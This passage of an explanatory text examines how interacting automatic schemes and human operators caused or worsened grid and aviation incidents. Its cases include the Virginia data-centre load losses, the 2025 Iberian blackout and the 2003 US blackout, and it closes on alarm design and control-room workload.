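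Überlingen therefore only partly supports the claim about coordination. The people involved clearly needed to know about each other's loops, but only 36 seconds remained after the advisory, and a discussion could have done more harm than good. The most useful coordination would have been an agreement, made years earlier, about which order takes priority. Even such an agreement is not a complete safeguard. In June 2011, a Germanwings Airbus near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of another aircraft, according to a summary of the Swiss report that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum. A controller's clearance had put the two on converging paths, and one crew first followed TCAS but then followed the controller.

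### Virginia, July 2024

Unlike at Überlingen, where people had to choose between two orders, two automatic schemes interacted in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024, and the grid's operators learned of it when about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand disappeared. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. NERC, the North American grid reliability body, published the official account, *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, in January 2025.

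One of the schemes was the power line's automatic reclosing. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a flashover caused by lightning, so a line's protection disconnects it and then automatically reconnects it in case the fault has gone. At about 7 pm, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent fault. The controls were set to reclose three times, with most attempts staggered between the line's two ends. Each attempt reconnected the fault, and protection disconnected it again within 66 milliseconds. The area's voltage therefore dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25% and 40% of normal.

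The other scheme belonged to the customers, who ran data centres. A data centre bridges a short dip with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a set of batteries, and most battery systems return to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. But some sites also count dips, and after a set number, typically three within a minute, they move to backup power and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. The rule is a sensible precaution for one building, because a supply that has failed three times in a minute may well fail again.

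The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. No utility equipment had disconnected any of it. With less power flowing, the voltage in the area rose to 7% above nominal, and operators switched off capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down. Frequency also rose slightly and took about four minutes to settle. NERC judged that neither rise posed a serious risk that day, but warned that the same behaviour would become more dangerous as data centres grew.

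The line's controls could detect the fault but had no information about the customers' counters. Each data centre measured only its own supply voltage, so it had no way to determine that the dips came from one line's routine reclosing, or that its neighbours were counting the same dips. The operators had not expected a loss of this kind. Nobody was responsible for checking one scheme against the other, which is a gap in Leveson's terms. The check is simple. If the second round of reclosing had started a minute after the first fault, with the later attempts delayed by the same amount, no one-minute period would have contained three dips. However, a healthy line would have taken longer to return to service after a brief fault.

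NERC advised utilities to consider this kind of load loss when configuring reclosing, ask large customers for models of how their equipment responds, and study how much load a fault could remove. Similar events continued, including one on 17 February 2025 in which about 1,500 MW of load dropped off the grid in the same area. NERC (2026) then reviewed cryptocurrency mines, which had also reduced their demand during voltage dips that protection had cleared normally.

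### The repeat of July 2026

On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of load in northern Virginia moved to backup power, the largest such loss that PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced. According to preliminary findings in Wharton's slides, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a conductor had pulled free of its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because poorly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Protection worked as designed, as it had in 2024, and the times of the two events show a similar sequence.

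| Seconds after the first fault | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | first fault, immediate reclose | first fault, immediate reclose |
| 16 | second attempt, one end; about 1,260 MW lost | second attempt, one end |
| 21 | second attempt, other end | second attempt, other end |
| 24 | | 2,970 MW lost |
| 76 | third attempt, one end | third attempt, one end |
| 81–82 | third attempt, other end | third attempt, other end |
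| 91 | | 1,099 MW lost |

PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* attributes the second loss of load in 2026 to the first. Low voltage caused one group of data centres to disconnect. This raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused more of them to disconnect 67 seconds later. Automatic equipment and operators then brought the voltage down, and the customers reconnected within half an hour. The two losses add up to more than the stated total, and the figures may change as the investigation continues.

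The first loss in 2026 came shortly after the third and fourth dips, so a counting scheme could explain it. But the preliminary findings do not identify one, and give the probable cause only as the way data centres respond to abnormal voltage.

The parties disagree about what to fix. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at AWS writing in a personal capacity, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the 2024 event came from two uncoordinated protection schemes. He wants data centres to drop counting schemes that keep a site off the grid for hours, and utilities to publish their reclosing practice, since customers cannot design around a sequence they have never seen. His employer has an interest in how regulators write the rules, but NERC's evidence supports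 him for 2024, when either a less sensitive counter or a different reclosing interval might have helped. For the second loss in 2026, Bernabeu's explanation seems at least as good, because high voltage alone may have triggered it.

New rules mostly put the duty on the data centres. Dominion, the local utility, requires large customers to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each (Egan and Choi, 2026, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*), which closely matches the 2024 sequence. AEP, another utility in PJM's region, asks them to ride through only two consecutive voltage excursions, so a site that disconnects at the third dip could still comply. PJM's own proposal would let data centres reduce their demand during a deep dip but require them to return to more than 90% of their earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. In Texas, similar rules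 exempt many sites that were already operating or had signed connection agreements by mid-November 2025.

National standards are further behind. Six days before the 2026 event, the US federal energy regulator ordered NERC to file a first set by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that these standards passed their final ballot in October and cover computing sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to the regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But NERC's first set deals mainly with connection requirements and data for models. PJM expects minimum rules for riding through disturbances to follow in 2027.

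### A test for any intervention

Before changing anything, an operator can ask which other loop will respond, in which direction, and how fast. When an engineer tunes thermostat A, thermostat B will counteract the change at about the same speed, so she needs to know whether B will stay on. For the controller in Zurich, the other loop was TCAS, which might give both crews orders within seconds, and one of those orders might contradict his. The direction is easy to get wrong when one action affects two quantities. In Spain in April 2025, for example, measures that damped swings in the grid also raised its voltage.

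The operators in Virginia who switched off capacitor banks faced a harder version of the same question. When data centres reconnect, their demand pulls the voltage down, and the capacitors that would have supported it are off. Operators know the voltage will fall, but how fast it falls depends on equipment inside the customers' buildings. Some battery systems reconnect within moments, while diesel rotary systems and sites whose equipment has counted three voltage dips usually stay disconnected until somebody reconnects them. Grid operators cannot see from the control room which sites will reconnect quickly, so NERC advises them to agree reconnection rates with large customers in advance.

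## The blackout in Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, Spain's grid operators damped two slow oscillations in the power system. Their measures also raised the voltage, and about ten minutes later the voltage began to rise faster than anyone could lower it. By 12:33:24, mainland Spain and Portugal had no electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, this was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

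### Reactive power and voltage

Grid electricity in Europe alternates at 50 cycles a second. Most of the energy on a line does useful work at the far end. Engineers call this flow active power and measure it in megawatts. The rest, called reactive power and measured in MVAr, only moves back and forth during each cycle, in and out of the electric and magnetic fields around wires, motors and transformers. By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it. A surplus raises the voltage nearby and a shortage lowers it, so operators control voltage mostly by balancing reactive power locally.

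Janusz Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London, explains in his slides that a power line both produces and absorbs reactive power (Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*). The electric field around the line produces a nearly constant amount, while the magnetic field absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. The voltage therefore falls when the line is heavily loaded and rises when it is nearly idle.

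Several kinds of equipment can correct the balance, at very different speeds. The times below come from *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2026), except the time for reactors, which is an assumption from the computer model in *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026).

| Equipment | How it affects the voltage | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional power station | a regulator adjusts reactive power continuously | a few hundred milliseconds |
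| STATCOM (a power-electronic compensator) | absorbs or produces reactive power as needed | about 100 milliseconds |
| Wind or solar plant in voltage-control mode | its inverters absorb or produce reactive power as needed | tens to a few hundred milliseconds |
| Transformer with adjustable taps | changes the ratio between its two voltages in steps | 30 to 120 seconds' delay before each step |
| Shunt reactor (a large coil), switched by hand | absorbs a fixed block of reactive power | 30 seconds |

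Spain's rules had its wind and solar plants run at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their active power instead of being adjusted to control voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs √(1/0.98² − 1), or about 0.203 MVAr, for each megawatt it generates. This helps to hold the voltage down while output is steady. But if output falls, absorption falls with it, even if the voltage is already too high. Albustami and Taha therefore treat an inverter in voltage-control mode as a control, and one at a fixed power factor only as a source of disturbances.

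Conventional power stations were left to do the fast work. Only ten were providing it that day, according to Bialek, and most were in the centre and north, while the wind and solar plants were mainly in the south-west. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that this was the lowest number since the start of the year. A generating unit in Andalusia, in the south, had dropped out the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ran security assessments and decided it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. The panel's slides in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) give this history and date the first large voltage swings to about 10:30.

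On the morning of the blackout, operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage, mainly on reactors and lines, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's big generating companies, paid for the review. The review warns that rapid switching can outpace the automated security checks that control rooms typically run every five or ten minutes.

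### Damping the oscillations

Groups of generators joined by long lines behave a little like weights joined by springs. When something disturbs one group, power surges back and forth between them until the swing dies away. From 12:03 to 12:08, power in Iberia oscillated at 0.63 Hz, or about once every 1.6 seconds. Power converters in one area of southern Spain drove this oscillation, according to POWER's account of the final report, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at an unnamed solar plant. A slower oscillation, at about 0.2 Hz or once every five seconds, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22 and followed a familiar pattern in which Iberia swings against eastern Europe.

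The Spanish and French operators had a common protocol for oscillations, and they followed it:

- They reconnected transmission lines inside Spain, ten by Bialek's count and eleven by others.
- They reduced the flow of power from Spain to France.
- They switched the high-voltage direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed power. It normally imitates an ordinary line, so its flow changes with conditions at each end.

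*Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) examines why reconnecting lines helps. Adding parallel lines between two regions stiffens the connection between them. In a standard test grid with four generators, the damping ratio was 4.4% with two lines between the regions, 6.5% with four and 7.0% with six. At a ratio of 4%, each swing is about 22% smaller than the one before.

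Their tests also suggest why reducing exports helps. With two lines, damping was only 2.4% when about 520 MW flowed between the regions, but 4.9% at 85 MW. Doubling the number of lines raised damping to 6.2% at the higher flow but changed it very little at the lower one. Which line is disconnected also matters. In a model of the western North American grid as it was in 1996, removing either of two lines between Oregon and California cut damping from 4.8% to about 2%, but removing the third made it negative, so that swings would grow. In April 2026, disconnecting one line near several solar plants in the eastern United States started a 0.22 Hz oscillation, which died out when operators reconnected the line.

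Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that damping in Spain rose from near zero to about 6% at the end of the faster oscillation and to about 4% at the end of the slower one. At 4%, a 0.2 Hz swing shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 46 seconds. The figure for the faster oscillation is harder to interpret, because a swing driven by a faulty converter looks undamped until the converter stops.

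EPRI, by contrast, found damping close to zero during the oscillations and took this as a sign that the measures were relatively ineffective. It also notes that the oscillations came back during the morning, and asks why nobody started hydroelectric plants, which grid operators elsewhere often use for damping. The near-zero estimates don't conflict with the later rise, since they describe damping while the oscillations were under way. EPRI's point about the oscillations returning is stronger, because the measures stopped each one but didn't remove its source.

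### How damping raised the voltage

If two identical lines share a flow of power and an operator connects a third, the lines together produce 50% more reactive power. Each line now carries two-thirds as much current as each of the original two did, so it absorbs four-ninths as much reactive power, and the three together absorb a third less than the two did. Both changes raise the voltage.

Reducing exports has a similar effect, because a 10% drop in current cuts reactive power absorption by 19%. Operators reduced exports by cutting solar generation in the south, according to Bialek, and those plants then absorbed less reactive power too. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors to support the voltage when it dipped during the oscillations. This was a reasonable response, but it removed absorption they would soon need.

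The change to the direct-current link probably did little by itself to raise the voltage. However, Albustami and Taha note that a converter in fixed-power mode does not help control voltage. Because its power was fixed, the link also kept sending electricity to France in the last seconds, when Spain was short of it.

By 12:32 both oscillations had subsided and the voltage on Spain's 400-kilovolt (kV) network had settled below 420 kV. This was within Spain's operating range, which was unusually wide. Its upper limit was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service, so at the top of the operating range some had no margin and others had 5 kV. An upper limit of 420 kV would have left margins of 15 to 20 kV.

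The two national operators had coordinated well on the oscillations, agreeing on a procedure in advance and carrying it out together. But the procedure did not allow enough for its effect on voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) draws the lesson that, in Britain too, established procedures can develop harmful side effects as a power system changes.

### From 12:32:00 to 12:33:24

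| Time | Event | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | large renewable plants at fixed power factor reduce their output | about 500 MW less |
| about the same time | small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW less |
| about the same time | local distribution networks draw more from the grid | 317 MW more demand |
| 12:32:57 | a transformer near Granada disconnects on overvoltage | 355 MW lost |
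| 12:33:16 | solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW lost |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW lost |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | |
| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | the direct-current link stops, and the system collapses | |

The three large disconnections add up to 2,010 MW. Adding the 525 MW from small units and extra demand gives about 2.5 GW, the panel's figure for the loss up to 12:33:18. The total excludes the first 500 MW, because those plants reduced their output but did not disconnect.

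The 500 MW drop in generation did start the reactive power problem. At a power factor of 0.98, plants that reduce their output by 500 MW absorb about 100 MVAr less (500 × 0.203). No rule limited how fast such plants could change their output, and according to ENTSO-E, some changed it so quickly that the effect was comparable to switching equipment on or off. The Granada transformer trip then removed 355 MW of generation and another 165 MVAr of absorption. That is more than twice what 355 MW would absorb at a power factor of 0.98, so the trip disturbed the voltage more than its size in megawatts suggests.

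From then on, each plant that disconnected because of high voltage raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, and more of them disconnected. A disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had delivered its output carried less power, so they absorbed less reactive power too. If the plants lost in the last two groups also absorbed 0.203 MVAr per megawatt, their disconnection removed about 340 MVAr of absorption in two seconds. The second large loss came nineteen seconds after the first, and the third followed only about one second later.

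### Why the safeguards did not work

Spain's shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of their capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E. Connecting reactors had helped steady the voltage until then, but operators had to decide on each one and switch it by hand, and they had no time to connect the rest. They also had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine.

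Automatic protection often acted too soon. The panel found that some plants' overvoltage protection was set below the limits in the rules, and that some plants disconnected without the delay that would let a brief spike pass. The transformer near Granada disconnected when the voltage on its 400 kV side was only 417.9 kV.

Protection systems often measure voltage inside the plant or its local network, which a transformer separates from the transmission grid. For example, the transformer's taps might be set so that 400 kV on the grid side gives 230 kV on a 220 kV local network. If the grid rises to 417.9 kV before the taps can move, the local network reaches about 240 kV, which is 9% above nominal, while the grid is only 4.5% above. An operator watching the transmission voltage would think the plant had plenty of margin when it had hardly any.

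Spain never had a voltage violation under the official incident scale, because the voltage exceeded 110% of nominal for 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026), a Spanish blog post, reproduces the section of the final report that gives these figures. The oscillations did not violate any of the incident scale's criteria either.

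Small solar installations made it even harder to see what was happening. Grid operators could neither monitor nor control most units under 1 MW. When a rooftop system disconnects, the house below it starts to draw power from the grid, which looks like a rise in demand in the control room. Such disconnections accounted for some of the 317 MW of extra demand before the Granada trip. Enlit reported that data from inverter manufacturers showed many of these systems disconnecting on overvoltage, even while the transmission voltage was acceptable. The disconnections also raised the transmission voltage. The south-west was exporting power, so when its towns drew more from the grid, less power flowed along the transmission lines, and the lines absorbed less reactive power.

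The last line of defence was load shedding, which automatically disconnects customers when generation can't meet demand. Such a shortage slows the generators, so a falling frequency triggers the disconnections. In Spain, load shedding disconnects pumps and industrial users between 49.8 and 49.0 Hz and starts on other customers at 49.0 Hz, according to EPRI's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025). On 28 April it worked as designed, but the frequency was falling because high voltage was disconnecting generators. Most customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, so shedding customers removed that absorption and again reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage and disconnected more generators. The load-shedding loop was correcting the frequency but worsening the voltage, much as the damping measures had improved stability but raised the voltage half an hour earlier.

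### What could have stopped it

The panel's simulations showed that more reactive power margin could have prevented the cascade. They also showed that even significantly more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning machines to keep turning at the same speed, would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. Critics of Spain's reliance on renewables had often blamed a lack of inertia, because wind and solar plants usually connect through electronics and add little of it. Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling Spain's interconnection capacity would not have stopped the blackout (The Sun).

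According to Albustami and Taha, the final report concludes that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only the automatic control of generators, STATCOMs and direct-current links could have limited the voltage. If the 38 seconds ended at 12:33:24, they began 11 seconds before the Granada transformer disconnected, so an operator who reacted instantly to the first large trip would still have been too late.

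Operators plausibly had two opportunities to make a difference earlier. About ten minutes passed between the end of the second oscillation and the final rise, and operators could have reconnected reactors in that time if they had known how little margin the plants had. They had even longer to decide whether to replace the missing unit in Andalusia. The panel's simulations compare levels of equipment rather than human decisions, so they can't show that a better-informed control room would have taken these opportunities.

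The panel recommends that generators control voltage dynamically, that plants align their protection settings with the system's needs, and that defence plans address fast voltage changes as well as falling frequency. It also recommends better detection of oscillations and closer data exchange between grid operators, distribution companies and generators. ENTSO-E points out that the technology for all this already exists.

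### Restoration

Most power stations need electricity to start. After a total blackout, operators can import it from a neighbouring grid or use a black start, in which a specially equipped station starts without outside power and then supplies others. Spain did both, importing power from France and Morocco. Several black starts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore power to those regions from neighbouring areas. Even so, eight separate islands of supply were running in Spain by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest.

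Portugal relied on two black-start plants, which started at 16:11 and 17:26 after earlier attempts failed. A line from Spain reconnected the country to the European grid at 18:36. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at about 04:00, though EPRI's early data suggest that the last Spanish customers did not get power back until late that morning.

People had hours rather than seconds to act during restoration, which depended on their talking to one another. Voice communication failed at some distribution companies and generators, and the panel lists this among the reasons restoration took so long.

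### The dispute over responsibility

The panel had no mandate to assign liability, but others quickly did. A month after the blackout, Red Eléctrica said publicly, "Our network did not fail. The operation did not fail." It said power stations had not provided the reactive power it expected. In its own report, Red Eléctrica (2025) added that static reactors can't make up for the dynamic control that generators are obliged to provide.

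The Spanish government's June 2025 report found too little voltage control, planning failures and premature disconnections, and pointed to Red Eléctrica (Giorgi, 2025). Generators' associations also stressed the lack of voltage control, but argued that the law had not allowed renewable plants to help provide it (Strategic Energy, 2025).

These positions conflict less than they seem to, partly because the rules required so little. Under a procedure from 2000, large conventional generators had to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and the service counted as delivered if 9 of the 12 samples taken in an hour met the requirement. Red Eléctrica calculated the required values only afterwards, for payment, and the procedure did not specify how fast a plant had to respond. On the morning of the blackout, several generators matched the reference in less than 75% of samples. The panel reported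 this without deciding whether they had broken the rules. Red Eléctrica can therefore fairly say that it got less support than it had planned for, and generators can reply with equal fairness that nobody had required them to react within seconds.

The panel had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution companies and generators, and the cause of many of the smaller disconnections is still unknown.

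The blackout revived political doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to phase out nuclear power, although the government denied a connection (Euronews (2026)). The panel's findings mostly support the government, since wind and solar plants can control voltage if the rules let them. But the way Spain had connected and operated those plants was one of the causes, and Bialek thinks the country expanded renewables quickly without adapting its controls enough.

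In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for alleged "serious" ones. Red Eléctrica has since begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage. It had identified the need for that change before the blackout but, according to UKERC, was still waiting for regulators to approve it when the blackout happened.

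## What a spreading disturbance does to the control room

On the morning of the blackout, Spain's operators switched reactors and lines by hand while oscillations came and went. Each time, they had to choose the equipment, predict the effect and check the result. A spreading disturbance adds to this work and makes the instruments harder to interpret, so operators can fall behind long before events become too fast for anyone to manage.

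### The escalation principle

Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, draw a general account of this process from real and simulated incidents in several industries. David Woods, who developed the extended control model with Hollnagel, and his colleague Emily Patterson call it the escalation principle. It works like this:

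1. A fault produces a series of disturbances, which travel along the couplings between parts of the system.
2. The disturbances change the data. Readings move and alarms arrive, often from equipment that has no fault.
3. Mental work grows. Operators have more to watch and more explanations to consider, and they must revise earlier conclusions and plans while protecting the equipment.
4. Coordination grows. Some of the necessary knowledge belongs to other people, and those whose own work the problem may affect need to hear about it.
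5. Poorly designed tools add work of their own, at the moment when operators can least afford it.

The main example is a hydraulic leak during a space shuttle launch. Several minutes into the ascent, a controller noticed that an auxiliary power unit was losing hydraulic fluid. The controllers for mechanical systems immediately recognised a leak, but had to decide whether it was bad enough to abort the mission. A quick calculation showed that the leak rate was below the abort limit.

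The controllers handling the leak then had to tell the flight director and the rest of mission control, and agree on a response before the shuttle reached orbit. Protecting the power units partly conflicted with finding out more about the leak. The team decided to shut down the units in a different order, which would yield more information, and told the astronauts. Controllers of other affected systems and the engineers who had designed the units then asked questions. A series of meetings followed about the planned docking with the Mir space station and the return to Earth.

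The nature of this fault was clear from the start and it never required an abort, but it ended up occupying several teams. The early stages went smoothly, partly because other controllers could overhear the news on mission control's shared audio channels without being called.

Most of the principle is close to common sense, since more trouble usually means more work. The claim about tools is more contestable. Woods and Patterson support it with case studies but give no workload measurements. They also argue that operators under pressure abandon troublesome tools, which hides the flaw from the designers. This is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to check against ordinary operating records.

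Operators have the most reason to talk to each other when a disturbance is spreading, but that is also when a conversation takes the most attention.

### Containing the effects while looking for the cause

Control-room operators often have to keep the process running, or shut it down safely, while they work out what is wrong with it. Woods described this combination of containment and diagnosis in a 1994 chapter on what he called disturbance management.

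The two tasks interfere with each other because containing the disturbance changes the evidence. In the hypothetical chemical plant described earlier, a cooling pump runs slowly, so liquid enters a distillation column too hot and the column's pressure rises. Suppose the pressure controller increases the cooling at the top of the column, the operator cuts the steam that heats the bottom, and the pressure returns to its setpoint.

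The normal pressure reading could mean that the pump has recovered, or that the controller, the operator's cut in steam, or both are compensating for a pump that is still faulty. If she assumes the pump has recovered and restores the steam, the pressure may climb again once the controller has no cooling left to add. The cooling valve's position would help her tell, because a valve almost fully open at normal pressure suggests that something is still wrong.

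Spain's operators had a similar problem, because they could not tell from a voltage reading alone how much of the rise came from their own measures to damp the oscillations.

People also find it hard to divide their attention between faults. Stanton (1994), in *Alarm initiated activities*, reviews experiments by Neville Moray and Rotenberg in which people managed faults in a simulated process. People dealing with one fault would not act on another. Eye-movement recordings showed that they looked at a fault many times before acting on it, so an operator who is not touching the controls may still be working hard. Moray and Rotenberg thought people most likely delayed because they wanted to finish with one fault before starting on the next.

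This habit, which researchers call cognitive lockup, can be useful because somebody who leaves a half-finished repair to deal with another fault may forget an important step. But the habit suits independent faults better than a cascade, in which the neglected disturbance may be the one that disconnects the next piece of equipment.

### Clumsy automation

Automation is supposed to free people for this kind of thinking. In 1989, the aviation researcher Earl Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that help operators most when they have little to do and require the most work when they are busy. For example, a flight management computer saves the crew work during the cruise, but if the runway changes late, a pilot may have to look down and type in a new approach near the ground.

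Average workload can hide the problem. A device that saves two minutes of work in each of eleven quiet hours but adds fifteen minutes in the twelfth still saves seven minutes per shift. If the emergency comes in the twelfth hour, the operators would be better off without the device. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) devotes a chapter to clumsy uses of computer technology, with cases from cockpits and operating rooms.

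Early AI diagnostic systems had the same weakness. Most were expert systems, programs that reasoned from knowledge collected from specialists. Developers expected them to diagnose problems largely by themselves. Users were reluctant to accept unexplained diagnoses, so developers added a feature that explained how the system had reached them.

According to Woods and Patterson, the system gave its whole explanation at once, after it had finished its analysis. This caused little trouble in tests on static problems, where nothing changed while the user read the explanation. In a live incident, operators were already testing their own hypotheses, taking corrective action and watching for new effects by the time the explanation appeared. The system had no way to determine whether its message was worth interrupting them. Its conclusions were also separate from the operators' other displays, so operators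 had to look away from the process to check them. They coped with these problems by ignoring the system.

People who solve a problem together usually explain their reasoning as they go, so colleagues can object or add something early. Woods and Patterson think the developers of automated diagnosis failed to see that diagnosis in a changing situation is cooperative work. The nuclear industry had already abandoned an early-1980s attempt to automate diagnosis with other techniques, because the systems could not work on their own and added to the operators' data overload.

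Bad timing may not be the whole explanation, though. Operators also have good reason to ignore a system that gives poor answers in unfamiliar situations, and Woods and Patterson do not separate the two explanations. Operators might have been more receptive to an accurate diagnosis that arrived in time, on a display they were already using.

### When alarms arrive too fast

Even a single alarm can be ambiguous. Stanton gives the example of an operator filling a tank when an alarm indicates that the pump has overheated. The pump may be faulty, its supply vessel may be empty, the pipe may be blocked or leaking, or somebody may have forgotten to open a valve. Stopping the pump protects it in every case but doesn't identify the cause. In a tightly coupled process with feedback loops, one event may set off several alarms, and it becomes hard to tell which indicate causes and which indicate effects.

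Alarm-management standards quantify how much an operator can handle. In the American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, the usual threshold for an alarm flood is more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. The flood is normally considered over when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. In steady operation, the usual target is about one alarm every ten minutes.

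EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, sets benchmarks for the number of alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Fewer than ten should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 will probably make the operator stop using the alarm system. These benchmarks are rough, since ten alarms that each require a complicated response may be worse than thirty that are plainly about the same pump.

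On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into the vessel. The excess eventually reached the flare system, where a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. The hydrocarbons exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously.

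In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. If each operator took ten seconds to read and acknowledge an alarm, without acting on it, the two together could clear 12 a minute, and more than 140 would still be waiting at the end.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, confirms that excessive alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists the false valve indication, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down.

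The design of the displays may have mattered more than the final flood of alarms. During the upset, which lasted about five hours, a display comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it could have revealed the blocked outlet. By the last 11 minutes, a tidier alarm list would have helped only if it had led the operators to stop the plant at once.

### When the alarms stop

A lack of alarms can mislead operators as badly as a flood of them. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern and midwestern United States and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio on the network of the utility FirstEnergy, whose alarm software had stopped working that afternoon without any warning to the operators. Engineers later traced the failure to a race condition between two processes in the software, the same general type of defect that erased DynamoDB's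 address record in 2025.

| Time on 14 August | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops |
| 14:27 | a 345-kilovolt line shared with the neighbouring utility AEP trips and recloses |
| 14:32 | AEP telephones FirstEnergy about the line |
| 15:05 | a second 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again to confirm the event of 14:27 |
| 15:32 | a third 345-kilovolt line disconnects |
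| from 15:35 | power stations and other control rooms report voltage spikes |
| 15:41 | the line that tripped at 14:27 disconnects for good |
| 16:05 | a fourth 345-kilovolt line disconnects, and the cascade spreads beyond Ohio |

According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), FirstEnergy's operators received no new alarms after 14:14, and more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the software. Stanton's chapter says that operators can also discover a problem by thinking of something to check, or by chance while doing something else. Both are less likely when operators take a quiet alarm list as evidence that the system is healthy. FirstEnergy's control room also lacked the large wall map of the network that many other control rooms have, on which somebody might have noticed that a line was out of service.

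Unlike the operators, the company's computer staff knew that the servers running the alarm software had failed, and they finished restarting them at 15:08. The alarms still did not work after the restart, but the computer staff did not check this with the operators.

MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, was supposed to monitor the grid across company boundaries, but it also lacked complete information. Its state estimator, a program that combines thousands of measurements into a consistent model of the grid, feeds a second program that tests what would happen if more equipment failed. Soon after noon, the estimator's results became unusable because it lacked the status of a line that had disconnected. An analyst switched off its automatic runs to fix the problem and forgot to switch them back on. When MISO noticed, missing data on a second line made the results unusable again. The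 tools were not fully working until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade became unstoppable.

People did talk to each other in the meantime. AEP had evidence from its protection equipment that the shared line had tripped, but at 15:19 FirstEnergy's operator told AEP that he had received no alarms and saw no problem. Staff at power stations reported disturbances on their generators but could not tell where they came from. At 15:36, MISO called about an overload that would occur if a particular line were lost. When the call began, MISO did not know that the line had disconnected four minutes earlier.

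Each caller had correct information, and it pointed to FirstEnergy's own network. Its operators checked the information against the alarm list, found nothing there, and suspected trouble elsewhere. They most needed to know that the list had stopped updating. NERC points out that if they had recognised the failure, they could also have warned MISO and the neighbouring systems, who could then have watched FirstEnergy's network more closely. No procedure specifically required such a warning.

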